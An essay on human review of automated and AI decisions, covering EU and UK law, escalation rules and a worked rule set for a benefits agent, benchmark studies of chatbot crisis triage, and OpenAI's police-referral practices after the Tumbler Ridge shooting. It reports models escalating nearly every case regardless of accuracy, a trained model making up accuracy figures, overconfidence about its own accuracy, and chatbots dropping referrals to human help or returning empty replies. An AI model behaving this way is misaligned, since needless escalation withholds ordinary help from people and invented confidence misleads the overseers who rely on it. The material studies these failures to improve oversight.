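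Specialised work doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) compared US immigration judges, who hear only immigration cases. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. At least one of them must often have been wrong. The stronger argument for specialists is that they can do things generalists cannot, such as interviewing a toddler or recognising dissociation. An agency should test whether their final decisions are also more accurate, for instance by giving the same files to specialists and generalists.

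### What the law requires

European and British law address human review in three main provisions.

| Law | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No decision with legal or similarly significant effects based solely on automated processing, with exceptions | Since 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, asylum and benefits; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
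| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations may automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards, including human intervention | Since 5 February 2026 |

The exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. EU data protection regulators say in their guidance that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a decision that someone merely signs as a routine still falls under Article 22.

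In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having another organisation's employee take the last step. The ruling does not apply directly to VioGén, because separate rules govern police data, but its reasoning suggests that a 95 percent acceptance rate matters legally as well as practically.

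Article 14 of the AI Act sets more specific requirements for reviewers, who must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them. The act classes AI as high-risk if police use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim. VioGén-2 may not count as AI, however, because according to the Spanish order it involves no machine learning and its cut-offs don't change as it operates.

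The British act, by contrast, replaced a general prohibition on significant automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, and these limits will cover many vulnerable people. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations assessing this must consider how far profiling determined the outcome.

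All three provisions protect people better from what software does to them than from what it misses. If a classifier fails to flag a suicidal user's message for specialist review, the company may say it has made no decision about her, and she will not know there is anything to contest.

### Whether human oversight makes bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which they generally cannot do. The requirement then gives governments a reason to adopt flawed tools, because a human is supposed to catch the mistakes. Blame can also fall on the frontline worker instead of on the people who bought or designed the tool. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight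 works, with public review before they go ahead.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people do sometimes catch errors, as Allegheny's screeners did when their tool displayed wrong scores. They can also argue that a person facing a grave decision is owed a hearing from someone who can listen and answer, even if the hearing does not improve accuracy. Finally, they can point to the Spanish court, which held the ministry liable and not just its officers.

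These replies show that oversight can work in particular places, which is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. His criticism is strongest when the reviewer only checks the software's output, sees the same data and has little time. It applies less to a specialist who interviews the person, because she adds information the software never had. An agency that cites "human review" as a safeguard should therefore have to say which of these jobs its reviewers do, and show how often they change an outcome and whether the changes help.

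### A test of real authority

A reviewer needs to see the full case to have the power that an organisation says she has. If she has the score and a summary but cannot open the full conversation, the earlier reports or the applicant's medical letter, she can check only the summary. She should have as much access as the case requires, and the organisation should log her access to deter browsing unrelated records.

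The reviewer's right to postpone a decision means little if a manager counts how many cases she closes per hour, or if the default takes effect while she waits for an interpreter. She needs to be able to pause the deadline for an adverse decision and order interim protection immediately.

A reviewer's authority depends on whether she can reverse the outcome. An asylum specialist who finds signs of torture but can only recommend removing the applicant from the border procedure must rely on an official who may never have met the applicant. A reviewer may reasonably have more authority to change an outcome in one direction than in the other. Spanish officers can increase a woman's protection on their own but cannot reduce it below the level the software assigns. A needless police visit to a chatbot user's home can do enough harm to justify requiring a second opinion before police are sent, provided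 that someone qualified to give it is on duty.

If a company's reviewer believes that a user is about to hurt someone, she should be able to act without approval from staff responsible for revenue, publicity or growth. Lawyers may advise on what the law permits, within a time limit, and a senior safety official may overrule her in writing. The record should name whoever made the final decision, which would help prevent disputes like the one at OpenAI over who decided.

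## Writing escalation rules for AI agents

Even a reviewer with full authority can act only on the cases that reach her, and AI agents increasingly decide which ones do. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to do work in several steps, such as reading a file, asking for a missing document and changing a record. Whoever deploys the agent has to write down when it must stop and pass the case to a person.

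### Talking with people and reading about them

Some agents talk with people who may be vulnerable, and others process files about people who never see the agent. These two jobs need different escalation rules, even when one agent does both. A benefits agent, for example, may answer a claimant's questions and also check his bank statements.

When an agent works from case files, escalation rules should depend more on what the agent is about to do than on what the person has said. In a conversation, if a claimant writes that he can't do this any more, the agent can ask whether he means the form or his life, and the claimant can ask for a human. An agent working only from a file can't check what is happening to him. If it is about to stop a man's payment, the file may show only three missed appointments, whether he is in hospital or stopped attending because he found a job. He is unlikely to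 object in time, because he doesn't know the payment is about to stop.

Nearly all the tests on vulnerable people cover conversations. The closest evidence on file work comes from routine business decisions, such as loan approvals.

### Who or what decides

In the simplest design, the language model that does the work also decides when to escalate. It has already read the whole case, so the decision takes little extra computation, but a model that has misread a case will probably also misjudge whether it needs a specialist. A separate classifier partly avoids that problem, and its operator can test it and adjust its threshold without changing the agent. Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect, but a rule such as "escalate if the claimant has no food" still needs something, usually another language model, to find that fact in free text. The last option is to combine all three, so that any of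 them can escalate a case and none can cancel another's escalation.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with a model's own judgement. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four checks for chatbot replies, one of which required a reply to someone in crisis to include a recognised crisis resource. In the first method, Llama 3.3 70B answered factual questions about each conversation, a text search looked for the US emergency and crisis numbers 911 and 988, and fixed rules turned the results into a verdict. In the second, the same model read the rules and judged each conversation directly.

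The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. In 65 of them, the reply already contained one of the numbers, but the judge model flagged 55 of those replies for lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked it only whether a resource was there, it answered yes for 54 of the 55, so it could find the resource but did not apply the rule correctly. The fixed rules more often misidentified a crisis, raising false alarms in 39 of the 81 conversations where the clinicians saw no violation, compared with 23 for the judge. Each method missed two of the 13 real violations, but 13 cases are too few to show which method is safer.

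Many of the rules' interventions came from a cautious default that filled in every unknown fact with the most worrying answer. The researchers tested this default on 500 health prompts that sounded risky but that at least four of seven safety models had rated harmless. Only 56 replies went through unchanged. Escalating every conversation with an unknown fact would have sent 431 of the 500 to a human. Short messages nearly always leave something in doubt, so an office with 300 review places for 10,000 cases could not escalate every doubtful one.

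It still seems best to let any of the three escalate, because they fail in different ways. This leads to more needless escalations, so each one needs narrow instructions.

### How models choose between acting and asking

If a model helps decide when to escalate a case, designers need to know how it behaves without a set threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this in eight models from four families. The tasks came from records of real decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

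Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. It also received a hint about how reliable such predictions were, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The researchers ran 250 cases per condition and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its implied threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Under the uncertainty rule, each threshold also implies how heavily the model weighs an error, which is shown in the last column.

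| Model | Implied threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold over 100 percent means that the fitted escalation rate stays above half even when predictions are perfect. The fit is rough, since several models did not escalate steadily less as accuracy rose. But thresholds vary widely between models, and neither model size nor family predicts them. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same company, yet their thresholds differ by 38 points. An agency that switched from one to the other to save money would change its escalation policy without deciding to.

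The researchers then removed the hint, so that a model's escalation rate reflected only its own estimate of its accuracy. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 percent was close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. How confident a model was had little relation to how cautious it was. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97 percent, the highest of the eight models, but still had a threshold over 100 percent.

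Instructions helped some models. When an error counted as much as four reviews, which set the threshold at 75 percent, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0 percent of cases. Telling the model this ratio raised the figure to 63.9 percent, and letting it reason at length barely changed it (61.9 percent), but doing both raised it to 78.8 percent. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7 percent to 75.8 percent with the ratio, 73.2 percent with more reasoning and 87.1 percent with both.

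Fine-tuning worked best. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in the training data.

When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model's score fell to about 84 percent. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent. This does no harm when an error counts as much as 50 reviews, because the threshold is then 98 percent and any such figure leads to escalation. When an error counts as much as four reviews, the exact figure matters, and the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

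The main obstacle to using the method for vulnerable people is getting a good estimate of the risk. An agency can't tell its benefits agent that 3 percent of claimants who write like this one are in danger unless it has reviewed enough such cases to know. Training can teach a model how to use a good estimate, but the estimate has to come from somewhere else. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that hand a task to a stronger model partway through. He proves that the avoidable loss depends on how badly calibrated the agent's estimate of its own success is, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated decision rule.

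### Tests on people in distress

When a person is distressed, the agent has to judge how soon they need help, which is a different question from whether its own prediction is right. Four tests published in 2026 approach this differently.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used a language model to help write 112 case descriptions, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. Each chatbot received one long message with all the relevant facts and recommended routine care or an assessment within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, or immediately. The 15 chatbots gave 415 answers about emergencies and rated the urgency too low in 23 of them (5.5 percent), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percent. Across all four levels, the chatbots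 gave 786 wrong answers, of which 763 were too urgent.

The chatbots rated their confidence as high for all 23 missed emergencies, so a trigger based on low confidence would have caught none of them. In many of these cases, the chatbot had detected that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but discounted this because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. Written triggers should therefore cover people who can't look after themselves, as well as people who talk about suicide.

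The chatbots ranked the cases in similar orders and differed mainly in where they set the cut-offs between levels. Applying a fixed correction to each chatbot's labels improved accuracy on reworded versions of the same cases without reducing the detection of emergencies. So an agency may do better to use a model's ranking and set the cut-off itself.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tests a safety layer that sits outside the chatbot. A small classifier reads each new message along with the earlier ones. If it flags a risk, a slower reasoning model checks whether the danger is real or whether the person is exaggerating or describing the past. If the danger seems real, the layer gives the chatbot a clinical protocol to follow in its next reply. Five psychologists read 662 simulated conversations, some with the layer and some without.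 Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, which developed the layer, but the psychologists did not know they were comparing two conditions.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covered far more models, with 125 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting. It tested each combination in conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated patients, about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or none of these. GPT-4o marked the conversations, and its marks matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 percent of items in a sample of 151.

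*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six general models with six built for medicine or mental health. The specialised models mostly did worse at recognising crises and tended to underestimate their severity. GPT-5.1 ranked first at responding to crises but seventh at identifying their type, so skill at one task does not reliably predict skill at the other.

| Test | Cases | Judges | Under-escalation | Over-escalation |
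|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 112 cases, one message each, 15 chatbots | Preset levels, checked against 50 clinicians | 5.5% of emergencies | 54% of routine cases and 80% of those needing care within a week |
| Areias and colleagues | 662 simulated conversations, two chatbots | Five psychologists | GPT-5-chat: 31.5% without the layer, 6.2% with it. Qwen3.5-27B: 63.9% and 4.3% | GPT-5-chat: 3.9% and 5.2%. Qwen3.5-27B: 6.5% and 8.1% |
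| Vowels and colleagues | 200 simulated patients, 125 set-ups | GPT-4o, calibrated on clinicians' ratings | Scores only; questions about risk averaged 79.9 out of 100 | Scores only |
| Xiong and colleagues | Messages in six crisis categories or none, 12 models | GPT-4.1, on a five-point scale | Most models often classed violent thoughts as no crisis | Part of the score; wrongly assuming a crisis can earn the lowest mark |

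The over-escalation figures for the safety layer cover only conversations where a psychologist saw a real risk. The layer also raised an alarm in about 15 percent of safe conversations, and nobody measured how those alarms would affect the people involved.

Newer models are better on some of these measures. Claude Fable 5 had the highest risk score in K-Bench, at 96.1, and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 99.0. Nearly every model got close to full marks for clinical judgement, but scores for asking the questions that establish how serious the danger is ranged from 22 to 93. Progress is also uneven within model families. Weilnhammer's team compared four pairs of older and newer chatbots, and the newer one caught more emergencies in two pairs, fewer in one and the same share in the other.

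Extra reasoning helped when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied the figures, but it did not help on average in K-Bench, where it raised the risk score in nine of 30 matched comparisons and lowered it in 21. This is plausibly because the business tasks required a correct calculation, while helping a worried patient requires asking a follow-up question.

### Risk that builds over many messages

A system that scores each message separately may never raise an alarm when the signs of danger are spread across several messages. For example, a person might say on Monday that he is tired, on Wednesday that his brother has gone, and on Friday that a neighbour is taking the dog.

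Even a system that reads the whole conversation can be late. The safety layer caught 92 percent of the risky conversations: 55 percent at the same message as the psychologists, 35 percent at least one turn later, and the remaining few earlier. Where more than one psychologist saw a risk, they agreed on the message where it began only 61 percent of the time. A rule that requires escalation "as soon as risk appears" therefore has no agreed starting point, and an agency can't easily test whether an agent has followed it.

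Checking every message also increases false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about a third of harmless 20-message conversations, because 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33. Mistakes within one conversation are probably related, so the real share would be lower, but a threshold that produces few false alarms per message can still flag many harmless conversations. Raising the threshold to reduce these false alarms makes it even easier to miss risk that builds gradually.

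Models can also stop pointing to human help as a conversation continues. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent models on 718 conversations written by clinicians. Models met 74.2 percent of the weighted criteria in single exchanges and 68.5 percent in longer conversations, most of which had three user messages. The researchers could not establish why, since the longer conversations may simply be harder. They also examined a sample of cases in which the model recognised the crisis but left out some of the practical help the clinicians had asked for. In 21 percent of the longer conversations in that sample, an earlier reply had pointed to human help but the last one did not.

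The safety layer did about as well in conversations of 11 to 18 turns as in shorter ones, so length alone may not be the problem. But a benefits claim lasts weeks, and none of these tests followed a person for that long. An agent therefore has to keep its record of earlier warning signs from one conversation to the next.

### A rule set for a benefits agent

The rules below are for an invented agency whose AI agent answers claimants' messages and prepares decisions on their files. The agency has specialists on duty day and night. It considers one missed case as bad as 50 needless reviews, so the score threshold is 2 percent. The first table lists the mandatory triggers.

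| Fact in a message or file | Who takes the case | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant mentions suicide, self-harm or hurting someone, or gives anything but a clear "no" when the agent asks | Crisis specialist | 10 minutes |
| The claimant can't eat, wash, take essential medicine or stay safe without help, and has none | Crisis specialist | 1 hour |
| The claimant has no food, heating or place to sleep tonight | Hardship specialist | 2 hours |
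| Someone else seems to control the claimant's money, phone or replies | Domestic abuse specialist | Same day |
| The claimant asks for a human, in any words | Any trained officer | Same day |
| The agent is about to recommend stopping, cutting or reclaiming a payment, and nobody has reached the claimant about the problem | Vulnerability officer | Before the payment changes |

The remaining rules apply to every case.

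1. Escalate whenever a row in the table applies. A low score or the agent's own confidence can't cancel this.
2. After each message or document, a separate classifier reads the whole conversation and file and estimates the chance that the claimant needs a specialist. Escalate at 2 percent. The highest estimate stands until a specialist clears it.
3. If an important fact is unknown, ask about it once. If the claimant doesn't answer, record "not known" and carry on, unless the next step could harm the claimant. In that case, escalate.
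4. From the moment of escalation, do not stop, cut or reclaim a payment, close the claim, record a missed deadline or send a letter threatening any of these. Keep making payments that are due and keep accepting documents.
5. Tell the claimant that the agent is software, that a person will read the messages, when to expect contact, and that payments will continue until then. Do not promise secrecy. If there may be a danger to life, give the emergency and crisis numbers first. If someone else may be reading, say only that a colleague will be in touch about the claim.
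6. Write a handover note that gives the trigger, the claimant's exact words, what is unknown, the next deadline, the steps already taken and what the claimant has heard. Attach the full conversation. Mark the agent's guesses as guesses.
7. If nobody accepts the case in time, alert a second specialist and then the duty manager. Tell the claimant about the delay. Do not close the case or return it to ordinary handling because time has run out. If there may be a danger to life, offer to connect a call to an outside crisis line and stay in the conversation. Only the duty manager may decide on outside notification without the claimant's agreement.

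Because of the 431 harmless prompts, Rule 3 automatically escalates unknown facts only when acting on a wrong guess would hurt someone. Rule 2 keeps the highest score because a cheerful message on Thursday does not undo a worrying one on Wednesday.

Writing the rules into the agent's instructions will not be enough. Rein's team showed models one of their own replies that had failed a clinician's criterion, next to a reply that met it. For 85 percent of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when given its wording, but did not choose that reply as the better message without the wording. Spelling out a rule should therefore help, but when a model was given its own account of what was missing, its next attempt met the criterion only 53 percent of the time. The payment system should enforce Rule 4 in particular, by blocking any stop order on an escalated case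 whatever the agent does.

The agency also needs a fixed message to send when the agent returns an empty reply, and it should count the empty reply as an escalation. In the same tests, one commercial model returned an empty reply in 7.5 percent of all conversations and in about a third of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated.

### One claimant's fortnight

In this example, a man of 51 is off work with a back injury. The agency has asked him for three months of bank statements and will stop his payments if the statements don't arrive within 14 days. The scores here are invented.

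On day 2 he asks whether photographs of the statements are acceptable. The agent says yes, and the classifier puts his risk at 0.4 percent. On day 6 he writes that he can't get to the library to print them, because his brother used to drive him and is gone now. The score rises to 1.1 percent. "Gone" could mean dead or living in another city, so the agent tells him he can post the originals and asks whether he has anyone to help him. He doesn't answer the question about help. The agent records "not known" and continues, since nothing harmful is about to happen.

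On day 9 he writes that they can stop the money if they like and that it makes no odds. Taken alone, this reads like an irritated man complaining about an office. Together with his earlier messages, it scores 1.7 percent, still under the threshold.

At 9:40 p.m. on day 12, he thanks the agent for being patient with him and mentions that a neighbour is having the dog. A keyword search would catch nothing in the message. Alone, it would score 0.6 percent, but the whole conversation now scores 7 percent, so rule 2 sends it to a specialist. Because the most likely explanation for that score is also the most serious, the agent asks him directly whether he is thinking of ending his life, and he replies, "Not tonight."

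That is not a clear "no", so the first mandatory trigger applies and the ten-minute limit starts. The agent gives him the crisis number and tells him that a specialist will ring by ten o'clock and that his payments will not stop on day 14. The payment system locks the claim. The handover note quotes his messages from days 6, 9 and 12 word for word. It also lists what is unknown: what happened to his brother, whether the claimant is alone and whether he has the means to hurt himself.

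The first specialist is on another call, so at 9:51 the alert goes to a second one, who accepts the case and rings him at 9:56. She learns that his brother died in the spring. After they talk about the night ahead, she extends the deadline by a month and arranges for an officer to help him get the statements from his bank.

A threshold of 1 percent would have served him better by putting him in touch with a person on day 6, but the agency would also have had to review many more people who only needed a lift. The rules could have done worse if he had stopped writing after day 9, because there would have been no new message to raise his score. Even then, the agent would have prepared to stop his payments on day 14, and the rule in the last row of the table would have sent his file to an officer because nobody had spoken to him.

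He might have been moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets. In that case, the agency would have asked him one awkward question, and a specialist would have spent a few minutes on the phone.

### How the rules could backfire

Claimants may stop confiding in the agent once they learn that it passes on what they say. A mother who drinks too much may fear that a remark about it will reach child protection, and she may be right. Psychologists judged that the safety layer did not make conversations noticeably colder, and that with Qwen3.5-27B it made them slightly warmer, but the patients were simulated, so the tests could not show whether real people would stay away next time. The agency can reduce the risk by keeping specialists separate from the staff who investigate fraud, and by publishing the short list of situations in which it would tell anyone outside the agency. It should also watch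 whether fewer claimants mention problems after it introduces the agent. Some people will still keep quiet, which is one reason the rules include triggers that don't depend on disclosure.

Agents may also learn to escalate whatever is difficult, partly because training that penalizes errors but not escalations rewards escalating everything. Two of the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested already leaned towards escalation, with thresholds over 100 percent. Penalizing escalations fixes the incentive but can produce an agent that keeps cases it should hand over. A reasonable compromise is to penalize escalations based only on the agent's uncertainty about routine work, and never those based on mandatory triggers or requests for a human. The agent should also finish whatever it safely can before the specialist takes over, so that it can't avoid sorting out muddled documents by escalating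 the case.

The best-supported objection is that many systems treat a helpline number as a handover. Rein's team found that in 35 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step the clinicians had specified, such as referral to the right crisis service. Most of these replies mentioned some source of human help, but about one in 18 mentioned none at any point. Even a perfect referral leaves the person to make the call, wait in another queue and repeat the story to someone who doesn't know about the claim. Vowels's team point out that general chatbots usually can't establish who or where a user is, contact a service, or find out whether help arrived.

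The number is still worth giving because some people would much rather ring a stranger than have an official ring them. Under the rules above, giving it counts as interim protection, and the agent remains responsible until a named person has accepted the case. The agency can promise that because it employs the specialists and has the claimant's phone number. A company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people, many using invented names, often has no specialist available and no phone number for the person at risk.

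## How chatbot companies send conversations to human reviewers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described in some detail what it does when a user seems dangerous or at risk. It published much of this after a mass shooting in Canada by a user whose account it had banned eight months earlier.

### From a flag to the police

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT when the cleaners leave an office building, names the manager who sacked him and writes that he has nothing left to lose. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan messages and behaviour for signs of danger, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise copies of known files. If they flag the conversation, a trained reviewer should then read it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in his earlier behaviour.

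The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, which few cases reach. Investigators rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not specified a target, a weapon and a time.

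OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to tell the police, and it doesn't report most of the users it bans. If a user threatens his former manager, a ban stops the chatbot from helping him but doesn't warn the manager. It also ends the conversation in which reviewers might have seen him move closer to acting. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban but doesn't describe a way to appeal against a police referral. Its account of the process also leaves out its criteria, the number of reviewers and any time limit for reviewing threats.

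### Danger to others and danger to oneself

OpenAI treats suicide differently from harm to others. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT instead gives the user a helpline and urges them to seek help. The April 2026 account also mentions the police only for harm to others.

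| User | Who outside OpenAI may hear | What has to be in place first |
|---|---|---|
| Adult who seems about to attack someone | Police | Nothing |
| Adult at risk of suicide | One person the user has chosen | The user and that person have both agreed |
| Adult at risk of suicide who has chosen nobody | Nobody | |
| Teenager in acute distress | Parents, and possibly the police | For parents, linked accounts |
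| Teenager whose account OpenAI deactivates over violence | Parents, and the police if the risk seems imminent | For parents, linked accounts |

The difference between adults in the table is justified. The manager has not agreed to bear any risk, whereas an adult who talks about suicide is mainly a danger to himself, and a police visit may make things worse for him. But some people are a danger to both themselves and others, such as the Canadian attacker, who killed eight people and then herself. Reviewers therefore need to ask about both suicide and danger to other people, whether they are handling a case as self-harm or as a threat.

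OpenAI can send parental alerts only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. If software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI can notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. It shares only what the parent needs to keep the child safe and gives no access to the conversation. Since July 2026, it has also alerted linked parents if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* reports that OpenAI has said it might also notify the police about a teenager who shows signs of self-harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that the company would do this if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

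The alerts cannot reach the parents of a teenager who never linked an account, and sometimes a parent causes the distress. If a girl writes that she wants to die because her father hits her, an alert to her father could put her in more danger. A reviewer should be able to withhold that alert and contact a child protection agency instead. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, support separate protections for minors but want evidence that OpenAI's protections work.

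### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, introduced in May 2026. A user nominates one adult as a trusted contact, and that person has a week to accept. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify their contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people reviews every case before a notice goes out, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious danger, OpenAI sends the contact a short message to tell them that self-harm came up in a worrying way, ask them to check in, and link to expert advice. The message contains no details or transcript.

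This design addresses several problems with outside notification. The user agrees to it in advance, when calmer, and chooses someone unlikely to arrive armed. The warning lets him speak to the contact himself. It could also lead him to close the app, but secret notices would probably damage trust more once users discovered them.

The one-hour aim covers only part of the wait. If software flags a message at 1 a.m. and a reviewer approves the notice at 1:50, the user's chosen contact, say his sister, may not see it until she wakes at seven. She will know only that self-harm came up, not whether her brother mentioned a bad night or a bottle of pills. OpenAI could let users decide in advance how much to share, perhaps including a sentence on how urgent the danger seems. It could also ask contacts to confirm that they have read the notice, and let users name a second contact in case the first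 does not.

The larger limitation is that the most isolated people may have nobody to nominate, and others will never open the settings page. For both groups, a flagged conversation leads to a helpline number and, from what OpenAI has described, no contact from a person.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that leaders overruled some who wanted to report it.

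Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has software to detect banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

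Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two weeks later and threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices, The Logic reported. O'Leary then wrote in her 26 February letter that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible "several months ago" and would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

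When Global News asked when the new criteria took effect, OpenAI did not give a date. If it was before the attack, OpenAI already held a file that met the criteria, and nobody had looked at it again. A company that lowers a threshold should therefore recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in March that OpenAI would do this, but a spokesperson did not confirm it to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

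In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The parents of a critically wounded girl had already sued (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026), and seven families filed suits in California days after the apology. Witnesses announced 30 more in September. The province's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026), and the province sued on 21 September. By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits and had asked a federal judge to dismiss them all (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

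### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

The main dispute is over who decided not to call the police, and why. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September suits allege OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled a recommendation to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. An earlier complaint, summarised by the AI Incident Database, alleges that the company feared setting a precedent that would oblige it to report every user its security team caught planning violence. Michigan Public (2026) reports a broader claim that ChatGPT played a crucial role in the attack.

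| Issue | What OpenAI admits | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2025 account | Software flagged it, and staff reviewed and banned it | Two reviewers saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities |
| The decision on the police | OpenAI considered a referral and decided that the case did not meet its threshold | Global affairs staff overruled the safety staff (OpenAI denies this) |
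| The second account | OpenAI did not find it until after the attack | OpenAI failed to act while the conversations continued |
| Responsibility | Altman apologised, and OpenAI would refer the account under its present criteria | OpenAI was negligent, and one call could have prevented the deaths |

*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) noted in September that nobody had proven the allegations or tested them in court, which is still true. On 3 December, a judge ordered that most of the chat logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed, be released on 8 December, with passages about weapons and explosives held back for now. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

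The logs should help outsiders judge how serious the warning was, although threats look more obvious to readers who know what happened next. The court cannot determine from the logs who overruled whom, so it will need OpenAI's internal messages and any record of the decision.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI gave its first substantial figure for referrals to law enforcement on 30 October 2026, in the post "Community safety report and new protections for teens". It had made over 200 in the third quarter. The company also announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and could end chats in which a user fixates on violence.

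Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not break that figure down by country or kind of threat, compare it with earlier quarters, or say how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations its software flagged or its staff reviewed. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week, or roughly one referral per quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users. That rate seems low, but nobody knows how many of those users were planning violence.

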